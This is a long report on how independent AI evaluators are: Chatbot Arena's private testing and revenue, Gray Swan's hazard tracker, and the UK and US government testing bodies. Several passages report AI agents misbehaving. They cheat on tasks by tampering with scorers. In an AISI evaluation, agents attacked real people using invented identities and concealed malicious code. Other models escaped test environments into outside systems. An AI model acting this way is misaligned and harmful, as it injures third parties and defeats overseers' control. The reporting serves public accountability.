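The paper's own simulation produced a larger gain, about 100 points from ten variants. Luck alone would cause a gain that large only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, which corresponds to roughly 30 votes per variant. With more votes than that, much of the gain has to come from real differences between the variants. The researchers also submitted their own private variants to the live Arena and found that identical or nearly identical models could receive noticeably different scores.

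If the Arena discarded the private votes and rated the released model only on new ones, the luck would disappear. But the developer would still have learned which style voters like best and could release the version with that style. It might even release a different version from the one voters rated. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download.

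The paper also found large differences in how much data developers received from the site. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its contests against a fixed opponent. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. An AI model judged these contests on a separate test built from Arena-style prompts, so the gain might have been smaller with human voters on the site.

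The Arena's organisers "vehemently denied" helping companies game the ranking, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. They replied that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that the system was not unfair to one company because another chose to run more tests. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody could use.

Giving every developer the same permission to test private versions would answer the charge of favouritism if they had all known about it, but a company that can afford to build 27 versions and choose the best would still gain more than a university group with one. The organisers have a stronger case for leaving unreleased models off the leaderboard, since a long list of abandoned prototypes would be of little use to a buyer. They could instead print beside each rating how many private versions the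 developer had tested, so that readers could judge how much selection had taken place.

### The Arena becomes a business

The Arena relied on grants and donations at first and had no revenue before it incorporated in April 2025, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. A month later it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). The venture firm Felicis led that round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, so the university where the project began now owns part of the company.

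Chatbot Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the Arena's users. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use the service to refine their models. Annualised revenue reached $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if a few large developers stopped buying.

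The Arena cannot easily sell votes, because the public casts them without knowing which model is which. But it decides which models to show, how often to show them and how many private tests to allow, and a customer might reasonably hope for generous treatment. The analyses would be a problem even if the Arena treated everyone alike, because they show developers what the voters prefer, and those same voters determine the ranking. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that sell human feedback for improving models. A developer that buys the analyses and uses them well should rise in the ranking, whether or not its model has become more accurate.

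Angelopoulos has also admitted that many people do not realise the Arena makes money and "still see us as like an open-source project". They presumably include some of its unpaid voters. In June 2026, Angelopoulos's message *$100M in eight months* thanked the voters for sustaining "a free and independent platform". It discloses the total revenue and mentions work with AI labs, but does not name the customers or say how much of the money comes from companies in the ranking.

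Other scoreboards have copied this business model. Design Arena raised $7.9 million in August 2026 and has about ten employees and 5.3 million users. Sacra reports that it earns most of its revenue by selling private evaluations and data on users' preferences to AI developers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models on ability, speed and price, sells subscriptions to businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies.

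### Gray Swan's tracker of dangerous behaviour

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public safety scoreboard that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so a buyer should not read much into small gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

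Gray Swan sells to the companies it ranks. It had more than 20 customers in May 2026, when it raised $40 million. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of Gray Swan's platform. The company's products include Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while an AI system is running, and Shade, which automatically attacks models to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan has a reason to please its customers, but it also has a reason to exaggerate dangers, because rankings that show models are easy to break help it sell protection.

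Gray Swan also tests models privately for developers before release. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them an automated attacker trained on strategies from the company's public red-teaming competitions. The tracker uses attacks from the same competitions. Gray Swan keeps the tracker's test items private, but paying developers can practise beforehand against attacks from the same source, which other developers first encounter in the public test.

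Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI, whose models took the first four places in the cheating test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in August 2024, as OpenAI (2024) announced. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company.

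The other results show no sign of a simple exchange of favours. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. A model from Nvidia, which is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, was the worst, with a 94.3% chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts. Gray Swan publishes the data behind its charts, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests without the private items.

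Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. The tracker's front page links to an independence policy but doesn't mention the company's sales to developers or Kolter's position at OpenAI. A bank comparing two models there would have to look elsewhere to learn that one developer is a Gray Swan customer and shares a director with Gray Swan.

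Some other evaluators disclose more, and others, such as METR, avoid the conflict by refusing developers' money. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their staff. In 2025, Anthropic employees donated 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, while the companies paid nothing. Epoch, the Arena and Gray Swan could publish this share of their own revenue beside their rankings without revealing any customer's secrets.

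## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a part of the government that tests frontier models, often before they are released. It is publicly funded, whereas Epoch AI, the Arena and Gray Swan all do paid work for companies whose models they rank. AISI has no legal power to obtain a model, so it relies on developers for access.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

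The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. In November 2023, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before release.

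In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. In his letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, he cited a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has kept working on both. In April 2026, for instance, it published an update on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, nevertheless presented the renaming as a retreat. The renaming matters less for independence than an agreement the government signed with Anthropic at about the same time. That agreement, on improving public services, made the government a partner of a company whose models it tests.

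The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI. The institute is now closer to the prime minister. It also shares a department with officials who are responsible for increasing the use of AI and may not welcome a finding that a popular model is unsafe.

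AISI's finances are hard to follow. Its description of itself mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" and priority access to top models, but gives no budget or pay scale. It also lists "over 30 technical staff", a level AISI had already passed by May 2024. An official figure from 2026 puts funding for the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI runs with outside partners, at £27 million. The programme chose its first 60 projects in February that year. The taskforce helped to establish the country's fastest supercomputer in 2023. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* identified the machine as Isambard-AI and said it would be among the most powerful in Europe.

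AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and opened a San Francisco office in 2024 partly to hire more. Former employees know how developers build and test their models, which an outsider would take years to learn. They may also have friends at those companies, or hope to go back. The critics of AEF-1 raised the same worry about private evaluators, and it still applies when the evaluators are civil servants.

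### How a test before release works

A test starts when a developer agrees to share a model. The developer may supply an unfinished version, or several over time. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at multiple stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes similar voluntary work with OpenAI, based on "deep system access". AISI can switch off the developer's filters against misuse, known as classifiers, to test the worst case.

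The institute's testers check whether a model will help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, whether its safeguards can be bypassed, and whether an agent shows signs that it will act against its user's wishes. They would not check whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right interest rate.

AISI shares its results with the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before launch, and uses them to inform ministers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a few organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had used that access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The developer may then summarise the findings in its system card, and AISI may publish its own account. AISI has published accounts of the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5,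 which was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. No British law requires AISI or the developer to publish anything, so when there is no published AISI result for a model, readers cannot tell whether AISI tested it.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, too late for a true pre-release test but before the weights were due to be released. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or force anyone to keep its filters on.

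CAISI (2026) reports two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do so.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
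|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete takeovers | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average and had been the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

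The evidence supports the headline finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders, but it is weaker on how dangerous the model is. By the rule of thumb for clean tests, zero successes in 41 rule out a success rate above about 7%, but only for flaws like those in the benchmark. One takeover in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to break into.

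The assessment also shows that testers can do less without a developer's help. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public and attackers could also obtain them.

### When a developer declines

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

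The reason became clearer later that month, when Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had refused for the second time within a month. The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for the reversal. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating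 the latest generation of models.

So a refusal had no legal consequence for the developer, and Britain recovered its access through diplomacy. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. AISI's position is especially weak because a foreign government can block its access even when the developer would rather allow it.

Members of Parliament have asked repeatedly whether the institute will get legal powers. In March 2025 Clark, a minister, spoke of an ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked directly about powers for AISI that July, Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the Lords much the same reply in October (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan was more open to the idea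 in August 2026, telling Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing if it came to seem useful (IT Pro, *Reports*).

The firmest proposal came on 18 November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy and makes recommendations on each. The second gap is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get early access, or that any action will follow when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

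A statute would help most with companies that want British customers, because Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling in Britain. It would help less with a developer abroad that publishes its weights for anyone to download. It could also put American companies in a difficult position if the US government again asked them to hold models back. On 30 November Burnham endorsed "independent verification" of developers as one of four principles for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. This is a negotiating position and gives AISI no new powers.

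### Agents that attacked real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent under test had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

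AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' classifiers were switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, since most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

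In the most serious case, an agent researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human rather than any technical barrier.

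AISI supervised the agents poorly. The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. General network monitoring eventually detected it, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer. AISI also had reasons to be wary. In April it had described an agent that worked out, from inside a closed test environment, which organisation was testing it. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider "quickly enough".

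Its disclosure was much better. AISI told GitHub before publishing, helped notify the users whom the agent had contacted, and released a technical report and a plain summary. It admitted that it had misconfigured some of the tasks, so that they appeared impossible to complete within the rules, and that it had never told the agents to leave real people alone. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) reported the incident to the House of Commons in *Artificial intelligence update*, together with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the government did not make the institute's staff available to Scientific American.

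The account is still AISI's own, and it is generous to the institute in places. It describes the episode as the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", although the agents were acting on the public internet and the evaluators had not expected what they did. An outside review would be a useful check on such judgements. AISI said it intended to bring in METR, the non-profit evaluator, and was still agreeing the scope with it. METR knows the work well, but critics object when developers choose their own reviewers and negotiate what they examine, as AISI was doing. AISI also defends open internet access and disabled filters as common practice among evaluators, and METR, as a fellow evaluator, may find it awkward to condemn them.

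The institute promised to justify internet access case by case, to monitor agents in real time with the ability to block them, to check that its tasks are solvable, and to search past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. By 1 October it had made some of the security changes and said that work remained. It had also begun to study the problem in simulation, where it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. On 23 October it published a further post on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI lists all of these follow-ups as its own work.

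### Who can call the institute to account

AISI answers first to ministers in the Cabinet Office, who can change its leaders, budget and priorities. Ministers have no obvious interest in publicising its mistakes, though Narayan did in this case.

Parliament can question those ministers and ask the institute for evidence, but it has had trouble getting an answer. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on the day of Narayan's statement. The committee had asked in July for a meeting, heard nothing definite for almost two months, and then received a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The move to the Cabinet Office may have made the problem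 worse, because the committee's formal job is to examine the business department.

The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, audits the Cabinet Office's accounts and can investigate whether public bodies give value for money. Its accountants could find out what AISI spends, but judging whether AISI should have let an agent onto the internet would take specialists, many of whom work for AISI or the companies it tests.

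The institute's public warnings are some evidence that it can speak freely. On 29 November de Zoete and a fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (reported in The Straits Times (2026), *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But the warning suited Burnham, who was about to call for international action. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, for example about a model the civil service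 had already adopted, would be stronger evidence of the institute's independence.

### What the institutes have agreed with one another

The international network of government institutes has concentrated on testing methods. In July 2025 it published a joint exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. It set out points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, and members met in Seoul that summer to continue working on best practice. Shared methods make it easier to compare results between countries, but they do not oblige a member to test a model, publish its findings or share the model.

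Britain has gone further in agreements with single countries, including Germany and Australia in 2026. In the most ambitious, made in April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The two were still working together in July 2026, when they collaborated on Kimi K3. Two months later, the White House asked American developers to keep their new models from the British.

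## The US government's testing centre and its unpublished framework

AISI's American counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it within NIST, the government's measurement institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the next day, NIST was using the new term on an existing web page, *Super intelligence* (2017). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

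### Mandate, money and directors

The centre cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. The Trump administration kept the testing but focused it on national security, mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the abilities of foreign models. It also made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing. The centre's staff have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they assess, because an unhappy company can stop cooperating.

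A November 2026 Associated Press investigation reported that the government allocates the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The centre's $10 million would not pay for many audits at the rough prices Brundage and colleagues give. It would cover between 17 and 33 audits at AAL-1, the shallowest of their four levels, or at most ten at AAL-2. An AAL-3 audit costs several million dollars a year for each developer, so the budget might cover three. The comparison is loose, since the centre tests models and does not audit whole companies, and civil servants may cost less than private auditors. But the centre also has to write guidance and help with standards from the same budget.

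In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In early November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, which probably left him little time to argue with a developer over an awkward test result.

### Testing models without their safeguards

On 5 May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). It had already formed partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release and study their abilities and security.

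Developers may supply versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. AISI also tests models this way, to see the worst case. Before a model reaches the public, the government would want to know whether a version without safeguards can help a tester grow a dangerous virus. If it can, protection depends on how well the developer guards the weights and how hard the filters are to get round, but if it can't, the safeguards matter much less for this danger.

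The agreements also support testing in classified settings. A tester may need to know state secrets to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies concerned with AI and national security. For example, a nuclear weapons scientist could assess an answer that nobody at NIST is qualified to judge.

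This is better access than most private evaluators get, but the developer decides whether to supply the stripped version. The centre shares its results so that developers can make "voluntary product improvements", but it cannot make them fix anything or delay a launch. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Moving more of this work into classified settings will improve some of the tests, but the public will learn less from them, even if nobody interferes with the results.

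### The order of 2 June

The president's executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to turn this cooperation into a regular procedure. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, had alarmed officials that spring. An earlier draft of the order would have asked companies for access to new models 90 days before release. The White House dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, and two weeks later Trump signed a version that asks for 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

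The order's wording is "up to 30 days", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so a company that offers only a week also complies. A month is enough for a set of standard tests, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix the problems they find and for the centre to test the fixes. If testing takes two weeks, and writing up and discussing the results takes another, about a week remains for fixing and retesting.

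The companies reasonably objected to a 90-day wait. Brundage and colleagues would count a developer as "leading" if its best model is within three months of the best in existence, so a wait that long could use up a developer's entire lead. A voluntary scheme makes this worse, because a company that waits falls behind any competitor that doesn't take part. A compulsory wait would remove that disadvantage against American competitors but not foreign ones.

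The order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance clearance for AI models. Yet in the same month, Forlini reports, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by putting them under export controls, then made them available again after working with the company to strengthen their security. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Developers deciding whether to take part in the "voluntary" reviews would have to consider what happened to Anthropic's models. The government therefore has more influence than the order's wording suggests, but this influence comes from powers that Congress did not design for testing AI, and it is hard to predict when officials will use them.

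The reviews apply to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, consults other agencies and then decides which models qualify, based on their results on a classified set of benchmarks. The order gave the agencies 60 days to set up this process. The Commerce Secretary helps to develop the benchmarks "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", which is the centre's parent body. That phrase was missing from the first draft, and it gives the institute a formal role in designing the benchmarks.

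Any such threshold will misclassify some models. Suppose the NSA covered every model that solved at least half of 40 secret hacking tasks. A model that solves 45% of such tasks on average would reach the threshold by luck about 32% of the time, and one that averages 55% would miss it about 21% of the time. The NSA could reduce the error by using more tasks or repeating the test. But a developer that can see neither the tasks nor the threshold has no good way to show that the agency made a mistake.

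The order also encourages companies to give some operators of critical infrastructure limited early access to new models. A bank could use this access to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get the same tool. The Treasury is to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and these operators coordinate their work.

All of this needs skilled people, and the government has struggled to hire them. The order relies on the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme launched in December 2025, to bring in more cyber specialists. The programme had brought in ten people by late May.

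### A framework shown to companies but not to the public

A separate framework, due on 1 August, set out the details of the reviews. Semafor reported that the White House had finished it on time, according to an official there, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. On 4 August, officials presented it in Washington to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini describes the version the companies reviewed as the current draft and could not establish whether it was final. The White House had no plans to publish the framework.

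Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. American agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments, as New York City did before finalising its rules on hiring software. Making the framework voluntary reduces the burden on companies, but it also lets the government skip that step, which leaves the public without a chance to comment.

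On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list. The signatories also included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, so it is less likely that they wanted the text only to help them argue for or against regulation.

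In the letter, ARI (2026) and the other groups argue that the government will get priority access to very powerful technology and may be able to "deny or restrict access for the general public". The export controls on Anthropic's models make this a practical concern. The groups also argue that Congress needs to read the framework while it considers its own legislation, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. Semafor raised a similar concern that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. For example, a start-up with money for four more months would want to know how long a review might delay its launch.

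The administration did not explain the secrecy at the time. Forlini suggests that it may have been protecting national security or avoiding comments from outside researchers. Some secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and benchmark makers hide their questions for the same reason. Hostile governments would also learn from a published list of hacking tasks which abilities the NSA fears most. The letter concedes that the government may have legitimate grounds to withhold some parts.

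These reasons apply to the test questions and thresholds, and perhaps to companies' trade secrets, but hardly to the procedure. The government could publish who carries out a review, how long it takes, what happens if the model does badly and whether the developer can appeal, without helping an attacker. The letter asks for roughly this when it requests the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", though publishing the standards in full could also reveal the thresholds. Publishing the procedure would let outsiders check whether the government treats a company it likes the same way as one it is fighting in court.

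### The accord of 29 September

The framework covers testing by the government, while the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, covers what companies should do themselves. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May and attended the August briefing, did not sign the accord.

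The accord followed several accidents. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

The accord is two pages long and asks for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

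- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent assessor judges whether the controls are working.
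- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

If a manager waived safety tests to keep a launch date, the checking team should tell the board committee, and if it did not, the outside auditor might discover the waiver. Large companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts, and it gives the board several ways to learn of problems.

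An example from OpenAI shows why such routes matter. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is right, staff had seen the danger and raised it, but the company failed to respond. An independent committee that had heard the concerns directly might have acted on them.

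The value of the outside audit depends on details the accord doesn't specify. As Desai objected, the accord sets no standard for assessors, so one developer could keep the promise with two weeks of black-box tests and another by letting in a team of specialists for a year. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also allows a developer to have its model tested without having its records checked, or the reverse.

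The outside assessor is also supposed to judge whether the company's controls work, so weak controls that operate as designed could earn a good report, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. These may eventually provide a common minimum, but the companies being assessed would be writing the criteria.

The board committee has a similar weakness. American law makes the audit committee of a listed company responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the accountants who audit its books. In Mascellino's account, the accord's committee receives the AI auditor's reports and follows up on them, but has no stated role in choosing or paying the auditor. It is also harder for a committee to be independent when one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and can decide who sits on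 its board, so he might replace committee members who insisted on delaying a model.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Trump said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission could in principle pursue a developer that advertised outside audits but never commissioned any, so the promise may have a little more legal force than the White House gave it.

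The accord acknowledges that lawmakers may later turn its measures into law, and Zuckerberg described it as "a start". But Trump still opposes new federal legislation on AI safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. But the accord includes a public promise of outside audits, a specific commitment that journalists, investors and the companies' own staff can ask about. Its effect will depend on who the auditors are and how much they are allowed to examine.

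### Fewer reports and a new chain of command

An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News found that the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. The companies were promising more outside scrutiny at the time. In August, Congress started asking why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

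The centre published its results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the halt must have been recent or incomplete. The centre may have stopped publishing altogether soon afterwards, or it may have stopped reporting on American models but continued reporting on Chinese ones. The second would be worse for a buyer than no reports at all, because reports that covered only the weaknesses of foreign models would mislead even if each one was accurate.

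The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets national standards, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the data, so families can compare cars before buying one. A bank choosing between two AI models no longer gets similar information from the centre, although taxpayers still pay for the tests.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around April. The government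 hired and fired a director within days at about the same time, but nobody has shown that the two events were connected.

By 8 November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, had given the Associated Press a slightly different account. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The June order had sent the Commerce Secretary's work on benchmarks through the director of NIST, who was now also the centre's acting head. Informal reporting to the White House could bypass the director, and it would leave outsiders with less of a record of who had seen a finding or asked for changes to it.

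Critics fear that political officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that such institutions need "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The concern is reasonable, since Kratsios's job includes promoting American leadership in AI, and a report that a leading American model is dangerous would be unwelcome. Britain created a similar conflict of interest when it moved AISI into the department that promotes the use of AI in government.

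Others think that the centre could benefit from being closer to the president, as it might gain prominence and more money, which it plainly needs. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The centre's warnings may also prevent more harm if they reach the people making decisions. The government was reorganising its work on AI in any case. In early October Trump announced a new body for it, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate policy. Trump has also commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers.

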